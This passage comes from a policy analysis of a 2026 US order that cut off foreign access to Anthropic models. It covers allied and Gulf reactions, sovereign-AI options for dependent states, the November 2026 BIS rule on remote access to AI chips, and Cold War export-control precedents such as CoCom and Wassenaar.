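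The third argument contradicts advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access and so suggests that BIS does not already have it.

Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though an expert can sometimes work out a program's source code from it. The comparison is a problem for Commerce's reading of the regulation, but it does not reduce the security risk of distillation.

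Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. BIS could therefore try the same argument on another developer, which would have to comply before a judge could review it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead publish a temporary classification with technical thresholds, so that developers would know which models worried the government.

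### How allies and the Gulf states reacted

European politicians treated the order as proof that Washington could switch off technology they depended on. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

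The timing was especially awkward for the European Union. On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. Less than two weeks later, the European Commission was working out what the order meant for EU citizens.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, from June 15 to 17. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" with the United States. French president Emmanuel Macron said he had raised the matter forcefully with Trump, according to Newsday (2026). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) that the European and U.S. economies already share technology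 and financial systems, so both gain if Europeans can use the best models safely.

Gulf users lost access too. tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide* describes the disruption for developers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi who used the models for programming and cybersecurity. Gulf governments do not appear to have complained publicly. The UAE had a good reason to stay quiet, because BIS was about to ease chip licensing for the country, which it did on July 10.

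But the UAE had already begun to diversify its AI investments and partnerships. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the Emirati state-backed investor MGX put money into the French developer Mistral as well as Stargate UAE. An Abu Dhabi university also worked with G42 on K2 Think, a reasoning model based on open weights from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. The think tank CEPA argues that the order hurt network defenders and helped Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

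### Did any ally get privileged access?

No ally is known to have received an exemption while the order was in force. At Evian, G7 leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models, according to three diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). They ended the summit promising to coordinate more closely on advanced AI but did not agree on a scheme, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The Commerce Department approved "trusted partners" nine days later, but Anthropic described the organizations that received Mythos 5 as American.

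Membership of Pax Silica made no difference to access. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on June 25, when nobody in Europe could use either model. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that Washington would treat allies as trusted partners for the most advanced AI "only in some cases".

When Commerce lifted the controls, allies got Fable 5 back on the same terms as everyone else. But on June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about restoring access to Mythos 5 for its international Glasswing partners. The model's successor, Mythos 5.1, went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September. Some of these partners may be in allied countries, but their access doesn't give their governments a right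 to the model.

A presidential order of June 2 also set up a voluntary process in which US agencies examine certain frontier models before any other trusted partner. The threshold for including a model is classified, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the August version of the review process did not include a public list of the partners with early access. An ally that wants early access therefore cannot see which partners have it or how they qualified.

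### Producer states and dependent states

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026) uses the suspension to examine what countries without a frontier developer can do. It divides the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all other countries to varying degrees. The two producers have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and all 50 of the top-ranked general-purpose models.

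The division is useful because it separates alliance from control. Britain is one of Washington's closest allies and has excellent AI researchers, but it is still a dependent state. Google DeepMind began in London but is owned by an American company. The division also hides some bargaining power. The Netherlands is a dependent state too, even though both producers want its lithography machines.

Woodward and Rogoyski are most concerned about cyber defense. They argue that attackers are starting to use frontier models, so defenders need comparable ones. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used an Anthropic coding agent against about 30 organizations and had it do an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Defenders have also benefited from AI. A Google agent found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database, and the developers fixed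 it before anyone exploited it.

After a cutoff, a hospital that obeys the law loses the model, but a criminal may be able to open an account under a false name or switch to a model with freely available weights. A state that depends on foreign models could then face attacks aided by near-frontier models without having frontier models for its defense.

This argument is more convincing about the future than about the present. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. They think a country with little money would get more protection by fixing these than by training a model. Much of their evidence about AI-run attacks also comes from one company's account of how others misused its product. Losing Fable 5 for 18 days was a nuisance for most defenders, but a longer cutoff from a much stronger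 model could do real damage.

They consider it unrealistic for dependent states to train their own frontier models. Since 2020, the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year, or about twelvefold every two years. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so reaching that level two years later takes an eighth of the compute. A determined country can therefore afford to build an older model but keeps falling further behind the newest one. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much.

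"Sovereign AI" usually means that a country controls the AI it relies on. Woodward and Rogoyski split this into parts that a smaller state can buy separately:

| What a state can buy | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Its own data centers to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest |
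| Open-weight models adapted to its languages and needs | Less than $10 million each |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| For comparison, a frontier training cluster of 100,000 chips | $3–5 billion |

They also recommend that important organizations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Since there are only two producer states, choosing suppliers from different states means using a Chinese one. That may suit a retailer in Brazil, but it would be a strange choice for a British power grid, and G42 could lose its American chips for doing so.

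### Guaranteed access by treaty

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate assurances like those they already seek for energy and defense supplies. The United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before imposing restrictions and exempt some of their users. Such an agreement would cost little and protect access to the best models rather than to a substitute.

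It would also need some technical preparation. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality on June 12, so a legal exemption for all Canadians would not have kept the models running that evening. An exemption for named organizations would have been more practical, as the June 26 list showed. Before any emergency, allies could agree on a list of hospitals, network operators and security agencies, and developers could verify those organizations' accounts.

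The main weakness of the promise is that Washington could break it in the emergency it was meant for. Allies faced a similar problem with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A treaty could still make American officials hesitate before cutting off access, and might at least give allies some notice.

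### Locally hosted weights

A government could ask an American developer for a licensed copy of a closed model and run that copy on its own computers. If Britain had held a copy of Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department could have stopped updates and future versions, but it could not have switched off the British copy by sending Anthropic a letter.

But if Anthropic itself ran the model in a London data center, it would still have to obey an American order. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made such an arrangement easy to set up in allied countries, but would not have protected those countries from a cutoff.

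The main weakness is that the developer and the US government would both have to agree to hand over the weights. A thief could copy them, and the recipient could remove the safeguards. BIS also has a much stronger legal claim over weights than over remote use, so it could block the transfer before the copy left the country. An ally might get an older or narrower model this way, but it is unlikely to get the newest one.

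### Open-weight models

People who have already downloaded an open-weight model don't need the US government's permission to keep using it. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are good enough to be a serious fallback. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on cybersecurity tasks. In a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the exercise once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The evaluators had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so customers would not normally get that level of performance from them.

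Running such a model is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. The weights alone would fill 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips. Many companies will therefore rent the model from a cloud provider, which a government can order to stop offering it. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to store the weights themselves and regularly practice switching to them.

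The main weakness is that a downloaded model becomes outdated, and its users depend on someone else to release the next one. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their best models. Washington could also press allies to avoid Chinese models, and in July it was reportedly considering restrictions at home. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies responded that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were arguing the other side in Washington the same week.

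CEPA overstates the case when it says, in an article on the ban's commercial effects, that no country can suddenly ban the use of open-source AI. A government can forbid its own hospitals to use a Chinese model, but it would find it much harder to take the model away from everyone at once, as happened with Fable 5.

### Joint development by middle powers

After the June order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the EU to pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Such a consortium could train models that Washington did not control. The allied project that Belfield proposes, by contrast, would have its data centers in the United States.

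Pooling would make much larger training runs affordable. The EU already plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Woodward and Rogoyski put a single American data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 550,000. The Europeans could train one model across several sites, but this would be less efficient because the sites would be in different countries.

The main weakness is that the consortium would need years to build a competitive model and would still depend on American-designed chips. In a CNAS index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The US government could not cut off access to the consortium's model by writing to its developer, but it could refuse to license the chips for the next one.

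The members would also have to protect themselves from each other. If the only copy of the model ran in France, a French government could cut off Canada much as the US government did in June. The consortium could avoid this by giving every member a copy of the weights, though each copy would need the same protection against theft.

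## The November 2026 US rule on chips and remote access

With its June order, the US Commerce Department tried to control who could use two AI models. In November 2026 it turned to a larger business, the renting of AI chips over a network. It issued an interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the public has commented, and the rule has been in force since November 19. It has two main parts:

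- Suppliers need a license for chips in any overseas data center that provides "significant" compute to companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau.
- Exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American company.

### How BIS brought renting under export control

Since November 2023, a Chinese company has needed a US license to put H100s in its own data center in Malaysia. Until this rule, it needed no license to rent the same chips there from a Malaysian company. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions that also weakened the legal case for the June order.

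The new BIS rule applies its license requirement to the chips. Its practical effect is close to treating remote access as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of findings by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes it. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that will provide significant compute, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

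The rule's test is where a data center's customers come from, and the data center itself can be almost anywhere. A site in Norway that serves a Beijing company is covered, for example. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the rule as restricting sales to data centers in arms-embargoed countries. A site in Virginia probably isn't covered, because the Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as a control on overseas data centers. A cloud company that rents out chips in Virginia ships nothing abroad, so the old advisory opinions still seem to protect it.

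This gives BIS a stronger legal basis than Commerce had in June. BIS has regulated shipments of chips from Taiwan to Malaysia for years, whereas it is debatable whether a question typed in Toronto is an export from California.

The requirement still applies to chips built into a foreign-made server. US rules normally exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster points out that suppliers cannot use that exemption here.

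BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption will be awkward to apply because some of the biggest Chinese customers, such as TikTok's creator ByteDance, both run recommender systems and train large language models. A data center operator would have to know which of the two a customer was using its chips for on a given day.

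BIS will review license applications case by case, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent large amounts of compute. A Chinese company now has a better chance of renting H200s from a Malaysian operator than of buying them for its own Malaysian subsidiary, since sales to such subsidiaries still face a presumption of denial. Favoring rental makes sense because an independent operator can close a customer's account.

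### Converting 12 million TPP into chips

"Significant" compute means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), or about 758 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia's newer GB300 racks hold 72 chips, each of which can perform about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity. The TPP of one chip is therefore 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, and the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

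Three full racks would exceed it. At the density Humain plans in Saudi Arabia, 200 chips need well under a megawatt of power.

This is a low threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one small buyer in a middle-tier country receive more than twice as much every year without a license. A Chinese developer cannot train a frontier model on 758 H100s. Under the same assumptions as for the Diffusion Rule's country cap, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount BIS once used to decide which model weights to control.

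Still, 758 H100s could do a lot of other work. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fits on 35, so a company could run many copies of it at once. BIS says it worries about running advanced models as well as training them, and lists cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation among the dangers. The threshold limits such uses only at a fairly large scale.

BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers" so that a customer cannot avoid the low threshold by dividing its order among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. They do not have to be near each other. Suppose a Thai operator rents a Shanghai company 500 H100s in Bangkok and 500 in Chiang Mai. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold. If the two sites work as one system, they provide 15.8 million,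 and the operator needs a license.

The harder case is a customer that rents 500 chips from each of ten unrelated companies. Each company would see only its own part. The customer might connect the sites to train one model, which could make them "linked", but it would have little reason to tell its suppliers. Training a model over such a network would be slow, but using the network to answer users' requests would be fairly easy.

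BIS also left some doubt about whether compute for several customers at one site is counted together or separately. Its introduction to the rule refers to compute for "companies" in one passage and for "an entity" in another. An operator with eight Chinese customers that rent 100 H100s each would be unwise to assume that each customer has a separate allowance. Morrison Foerster advises companies with many sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and to send BIS comments on how it adds up compute across linked sites.

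### The deadline for existing operators

Data centers that were already providing significant compute to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. After that, those without one must stop or "face future export restrictions". In practice, BIS could refuse their next order of chips.

The requirement also covers operators that change customers later. If a Brazilian company bought chips in 2025 to serve local banks and then rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer in 2027, someone has to apply for a license, even though the chips do not move. According to BIS, the applicant can be the owner, the operator or another party that makes the transfer. The applicant need not have taken part in the original purchase.

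This is the part of the rule that comes closest to regulating the service itself and that companies are most likely to challenge. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects "significant but contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions can reasonably complain that BIS told them renting was allowed.

BIS had taken a milder approach only months earlier, in its guidance of May 31, 2026 on chips that Chinese-owned companies had obtained without a license. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that, until further notice, data centers holding such chips did not have to stop using or servicing them. BIS extended this tolerance to "bona fide operators". The November rule, by contrast, gives operators that rent to Chinese companies a deadline to act.

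Sellers got a shorter grace period. Qualifying shipments already on their way on November 19 need no new license if they arrive by December 21.

### What changes for the Gulf states

The rule restores the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These cover Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, while the UAE has had its own arrangement since July 2026.

The restored requirement changes little in practice for exporters to the Gulf, because they kept applying for licenses while the Diffusion Rule went unenforced. Nothing in BIS's summary of the new rule revokes any license, so G42's and Humain's November 2025 approvals, each for 35,000 GB300-class systems, should remain valid.

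A company approved to receive chips may still need a license to let others use them. Humain would now need another license to rent more than 200 of its 35,000 chips, or about 0.6%, to a Chinese company. So would G42, because its exemption in the UAE never covered forbidden end uses. Microsoft or Amazon would also need one in Abu Dhabi, because BIS gave American companies no general exemption from the remote-access control.

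The rule therefore gives Washington a legal basis to stop what critics of the Gulf deals feared most. Operators are still responsible for detecting it and must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

### Five more countries on the license list

BIS chose Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Before the rule, exporters could generally ship advanced chips to all five without a license, as long as neither the buyer nor the end use raised a problem.

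This license requirement does not apply if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that whoever exports or otherwise transfers the chips reports the transaction. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Diffusion Rule would also have favored American cloud companies, but it would have limited each to keeping 7% of its AI compute in any one country of this kind. BIS mentions no such limit in its summary of the new exclusion.

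The list can grow quickly because the commerce secretary can add a country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The secretary of state need not be involved, even though the State Department runs Pax Silica and would have to explain the decision to an offended member. Canada and Mexico could join the list the same way.

BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It says it may restrict imports from them, impose new license requirements, downgrade their status under US export rules, or add companies involved in evasion to the Entity List. These threats give governments a reason to police their own data centers even without an agreement to do so. They would work better if BIS explained what a government must do to avoid them. Its summary doesn't say what counts as tolerating evasion, or list the steps Malaysia, for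 example, could take to regain license-free trade.

The new rule restricts chip designers as well as buyers because BIS wants to stop companies from designing their own AI chips in one country and having them made in another. Under an earlier rule, factories that make or package certain advanced logic chips must presume that these are AI chips for data centers unless they can show otherwise in one of several permitted ways. BIS now allows fewer of those ways for designers in places that need a license for AI chips. A Singaporean startup that designs an advanced processor for some other purpose may therefore find it harder to get TSMC to make it.

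### Two data center owners in Singapore

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, 2026. BIS dated its press release on the new rule the same day. The rule appeared for public inspection on November 16 and took effect on November 19.

Suppose a Singaporean company and an American company own neighboring data centers in Singapore, and each orders 1,000 GB300 chips.

| Transaction | Singaporean owner | American owner |
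|---|---|---|
| Receiving the chips before November 19 | Generally no license | Generally no license |
| Receiving them now | License | No license, if the supplier files reports |
| Renting 150 chips to one Chinese company, with no other such customers | No license under the remote-access control | No license under the remote-access control |
| Renting 300 chips to a Chinese company | License | License |
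| Renting 300 chips to a Japanese company | No license under the remote-access control | No license under the remote-access control |

Singapore's signature does not affect any entry in the table. The two owners are in the same country, under the same police and courts, and differ only in where the parent company has its headquarters. A Japanese owner would be in the same position as the Singaporean one. It could generally receive the chips in Osaka without a license but would need one to put them in Singapore, even though Japan and Singapore are both founders of Pax Silica.

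The Singaporean owner can apply for a license and accept the delay, rent its building and power supply to an American cloud company, which can get the chips more easily, or sell itself to one. G42 has reportedly considered a similar sale to keep its access after April 2027. In both countries, American ownership secures access under US rules more reliably than the host government's cooperation does.

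Membership did give Singapore a seat in the declaration's working groups, where it can argue for better treatment, but it could have made the same case through its embassy. Singapore was already in contact with US authorities about the details of the rule by November 17, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026).

Different parts of the US government were in charge of the declaration and the rule, which partly explains this sequence. The State Department organized the declaration. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This is unusual, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

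The two decisions are compatible, since the US can trust Singapore's government while distrusting some of the companies registered there, and a declaration does not prevent smuggling. But when the US offers partnership and announces a new license requirement in the same week, candidate countries have little reason to expect chips in return for joining its bloc.

### Megaspeed and the evidence of diversion

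The best-known case behind the rule concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Before BIS released the rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it was nearly ready and could help the department answer its critics.

The investigation into Megaspeed concerns one company, and a suspicion isn't proof. It also does little to explain why BIS listed Brazil.

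According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis data shows that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At the number of chips per gigawatt planned for Humain's data centers, that would be very roughly 480,000 chips, almost as many as the UAE may import in a year under its agreement with Washington. Even if the true figure is only half the estimate, diversion has given China more compute than most members of Pax Silica have.

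This evidence supports the license requirement for the five countries better than it supports the control on renting, because it concerns chips that were shipped to China rather than accessed remotely. Justifying the control on renting requires knowing how much compute Chinese companies were renting abroad, and the best indication of that is the rule's effect. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled in less than three weeks after the rule came out. Some of it may return once operators have licenses, but the amount suggests that renting was much more than a marginal loophole.

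BIS gives less detail. Its summary refers to an elevated risk in the five countries but gives no figure for any of them. A government that wants to get off the list would benefit from knowing what it had done wrong, though the US government may have good reasons to keep its intelligence secret.

### Objections and replies

Singapore responded on November 16. A government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" and said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The spokesperson did not deny that diversion had happened or promise that Singapore would enforce American export rules as if they were its own.

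Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises practical questions about how Washington chose the countries, whether it has enough people to enforce the rule, and what compliance will cost. Enforcement is probably a bigger weakness than the choice of countries, though that choice matters most to the governments concerned. To find a violation of the remote-access control, officials have to know who is behind a customer account, how many chips it uses and whether the data center shares work with another site. The operator holds most of that information, and it earns money from the customer.

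The cost of complying will burden small operators most. Amazon and Microsoft already have large compliance departments, while a new data center company in Jakarta may have to hire lawyers to trace the ownership of each foreign customer. It also needs a license for its chips, but its American competitors do not. The rule could therefore shift business toward American cloud companies, intentionally or not. Governments that want their own AI industry will not welcome this, though Washington may.

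Supporters of the rule see it as overdue. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", because a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip should not be able to rent it abroad. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His claim is accurate only because Nvidia now has better chips than the H200, which is available to Chinese buyers under the January policy.

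That policy also creates the most serious problem for the new rule. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move their training to China and run the finished models from data centers abroad. They can buy H200s at home with a license, and they can serve users from small sites that each stay below the threshold. If they do, Washington will have less control over the training than before.

BIS can reply that overseas data centers were offering Chinese companies newer chips than the H200, and that the January policy in the Federal Register limits how many chips China can buy. This reply is sound as long as Washington keeps the sales limits tight. If it loosens them, the main effect of the rule will have been to move Chinese training out of countries where American officials can ask for an inspection and into China, where they can't.

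BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, about a month before existing operators must have their licenses. The threshold is the easiest part of the rule to change. A higher threshold would exempt many small operators, while a lower one would make it harder to run Chinese models abroad from many small sites.

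## How the blocs fit with export-control regimes and international agreements

America's allies had no vote on the November 2026 chip rule. They had more say during the Cold War, when an American company that wanted to sell a restricted computer to the Soviet Union needed the consent of every partner government in a committee called CoCom. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which is looser and includes Russia, replaced CoCom in the 1990s. Controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment have developed mostly outside Wassenaar.

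### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in January 1950 with the United States and six Western European countries as members. Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Japan in 1953. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for the US Congress, the founders probably never put their agreement in writing. CoCom could not enforce its decisions, and its members had no legal duty to follow them.

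Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with possible military uses. They argued mostly about the industrial goods. A member needed an exception to sell embargoed industrial goods to a communist country, and representatives met in Paris every week to consider requests. Decisions had to be unanimous, so France or Japan could stop an American sale.

In CoCom, the United States wanted the strictest embargo, yet by the 1970s it was making about half of the requests for exceptions. It led the world in computers, which were among the most common items on the list. Similarly, the United States now leads the effort to keep AI chips from China but has also opened the way for H200 sales there. Under CoCom's rules, Japan or the Netherlands could have vetoed those sales.

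At first, American aid held CoCom together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. A US law allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that sold banned goods to the East, but Washington never did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the allies pressed for a shorter embargo list. The list fell from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, then rose to about 150.

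An AI bloc that relies on access to chips could lose its leverage the same way once its members value trade with China more than that access. But CoCom survived the loss of leverage. The 1979 study found that European and Japanese governments still considered it useful long after Washington had stopped paying for their cooperation. Their veto may have helped by making the controls partly their own.

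However, the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), a Cold War note that the agency later released, warns that the veto let any member block CoCom's work when security and trade interests diverged. It describes self-reporting as perhaps an even greater limitation, since CoCom depended on exporters to tell their governments what they were selling. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, getting around the controls by misdescribing them. BIS depends on data center operators in much the same way to police remote access.

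### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994 because they had decided that an embargo against the East no longer made sense. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began operating in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. It now has 42 members, and China is not among them.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on a list of weapons and a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government controls the listed items under its own law and decides whether to approve a sale. Members report certain sales and refusals to each other every six months. A WTO publication describes Wassenaar decisions as politically binding, which means that governments have promised to follow them but are not legally required to.

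Unlike a CoCom member, a Wassenaar member cannot block another member's sale, but it can keep a new technology off the control list. Russia has done this repeatedly since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) names quantum technology, advanced chipmaking tools and industrial 3D printing among the areas where members could not agree.

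Expelling Russia would remove this obstacle, but Wassenaar would still suit an AI bloc poorly. By its own description, it "is not directed against any state or group of states", whereas American chip controls are mainly meant to hold back China.

Canada and Mexico belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but none of the six Gulf states does. Israel, Singapore, Qatar, the UAE, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama have signed Pax Silica, the non-binding supply-chain declaration, but are not members of Wassenaar. Countries can copy the Wassenaar lists into their own law without joining, as Israel and Singapore have largely done. But the United States cannot rely on Wassenaar to coordinate controls with the UAE, to which it has approved some of its largest chip exports.

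### Controls outside Wassenaar

When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, its companies risked losing sales to foreign competitors. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls in 2023, after months of talks with Washington. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Dutch government began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in September. The Dutch had already kept ASML's best machines, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) models, out of China.

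Because both governments acted under national law, they could require licenses without Moscow's consent and grant them without Washington's. Germany, Italy, France and Finland later added national controls on some emerging technologies. This created a new problem within the EU, because a company could need a license to export a machine from Italy but not from a neighboring member state.

The European Commission has only limited scope to control items that the international regimes have not agreed on, according to Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026). It got around this limit by using a separate promise, made by EU governments that belong to Wassenaar, to control certain additional items uniformly. The Commission treated that promise as grounds for adding the items to the common list, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European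 Parliament and the Council* (2026). The first of these "500-series" controls took effect in November 2025, and Britain adopted a similar set a month later.

The EU's latest update to its export controls took effect on November 20, 2026, one day after the American rule on remote access. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) lists new controls on equipment for EUV lithography and for cleaning single wafers. The update also covers some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

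The EU also has a general authorization that lets European companies ship most listed items to the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland without applying for individual licenses. Pillsbury's list of these countries does not include South Korea, Singapore or any Gulf state.

Wassenaar is still working, though slowly. The EU's 2026 update includes changes that Wassenaar members agreed on in 2025. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that the export-control regimes continued to make small changes to their lists and that nobody made a serious effort to dismantle them. Governments seem to use Wassenaar for controls that Russia will accept and smaller groups for the rest.

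### The exception for equivalent controls

In September 2024 BIS began requiring licenses worldwide for quantum computers, certain chipmaking tools, metal 3D printers and the technology for an advanced type of transistor. It then created a license exception, Implemented Export Controls, to reward countries that match American controls. If a country adopts equivalent controls on an item, BIS adds the country to a public table, and exporters can ship the item there without a license. BIS's *Implemented Export Control (IEC)* also allows shipments among the listed countries.

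BIS sets the eligible destinations separately for each item. The December 2, 2024 version of its *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* lists Britain, Italy, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands for every item, and nine other countries for some items. All 14 are Wassenaar members. The table below compares this group with the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration, and with the Gulf and North American states.

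| State | Signed the San Francisco Declaration | In Wassenaar | Eligible for the exception, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Issues the exception |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Every listed item |
| Australia, Japan | Yes | Yes | Some items |
| India, South Korea | Yes | Yes | No |
| Israel, Qatar, Singapore, UAE | Yes | No | No |
| Netherlands | No | Yes | Every listed item |
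| Canada | No | Yes | Some items |
| Mexico | No | Yes | No |
| Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Saudi Arabia | No | No | No |

Only three of the United States' nine San Francisco partners had matched enough American export controls to qualify for any item. The Netherlands had matched all of the controls but did not sign.

This exception is closer than any other arrangement in force to the admission process in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which is open to any state that meets a standard. A government knows what it has to do, its companies get a definite benefit, and BIS can remove a country from the table if its controls lapse. The exception also remains compatible with Wassenaar, since US law requires the United States to keep proposing the items for the regime's list, as BIS acknowledged when it issued the rule.

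The exception does not cover AI chips. BIS could extend it to them, which would give Singapore or Malaysia a clear way to regain license-free trade. Equivalent laws would not be enough, because Singapore already has export controls and BIS still considers it a diversion risk. BIS would also have to judge enforcement, for example by counting inspections and prosecutions. That would be harder than comparing two lists, but fairer than leaving a government to guess what BIS wants.

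### The 2026 dispute over ASML

The Netherlands already controls exports of the machines that most worry the US government, but the two governments disagree over how far the controls should go and who should decide. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to align their controls with America's, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they did not, the United States would impose its own restrictions on their equipment.

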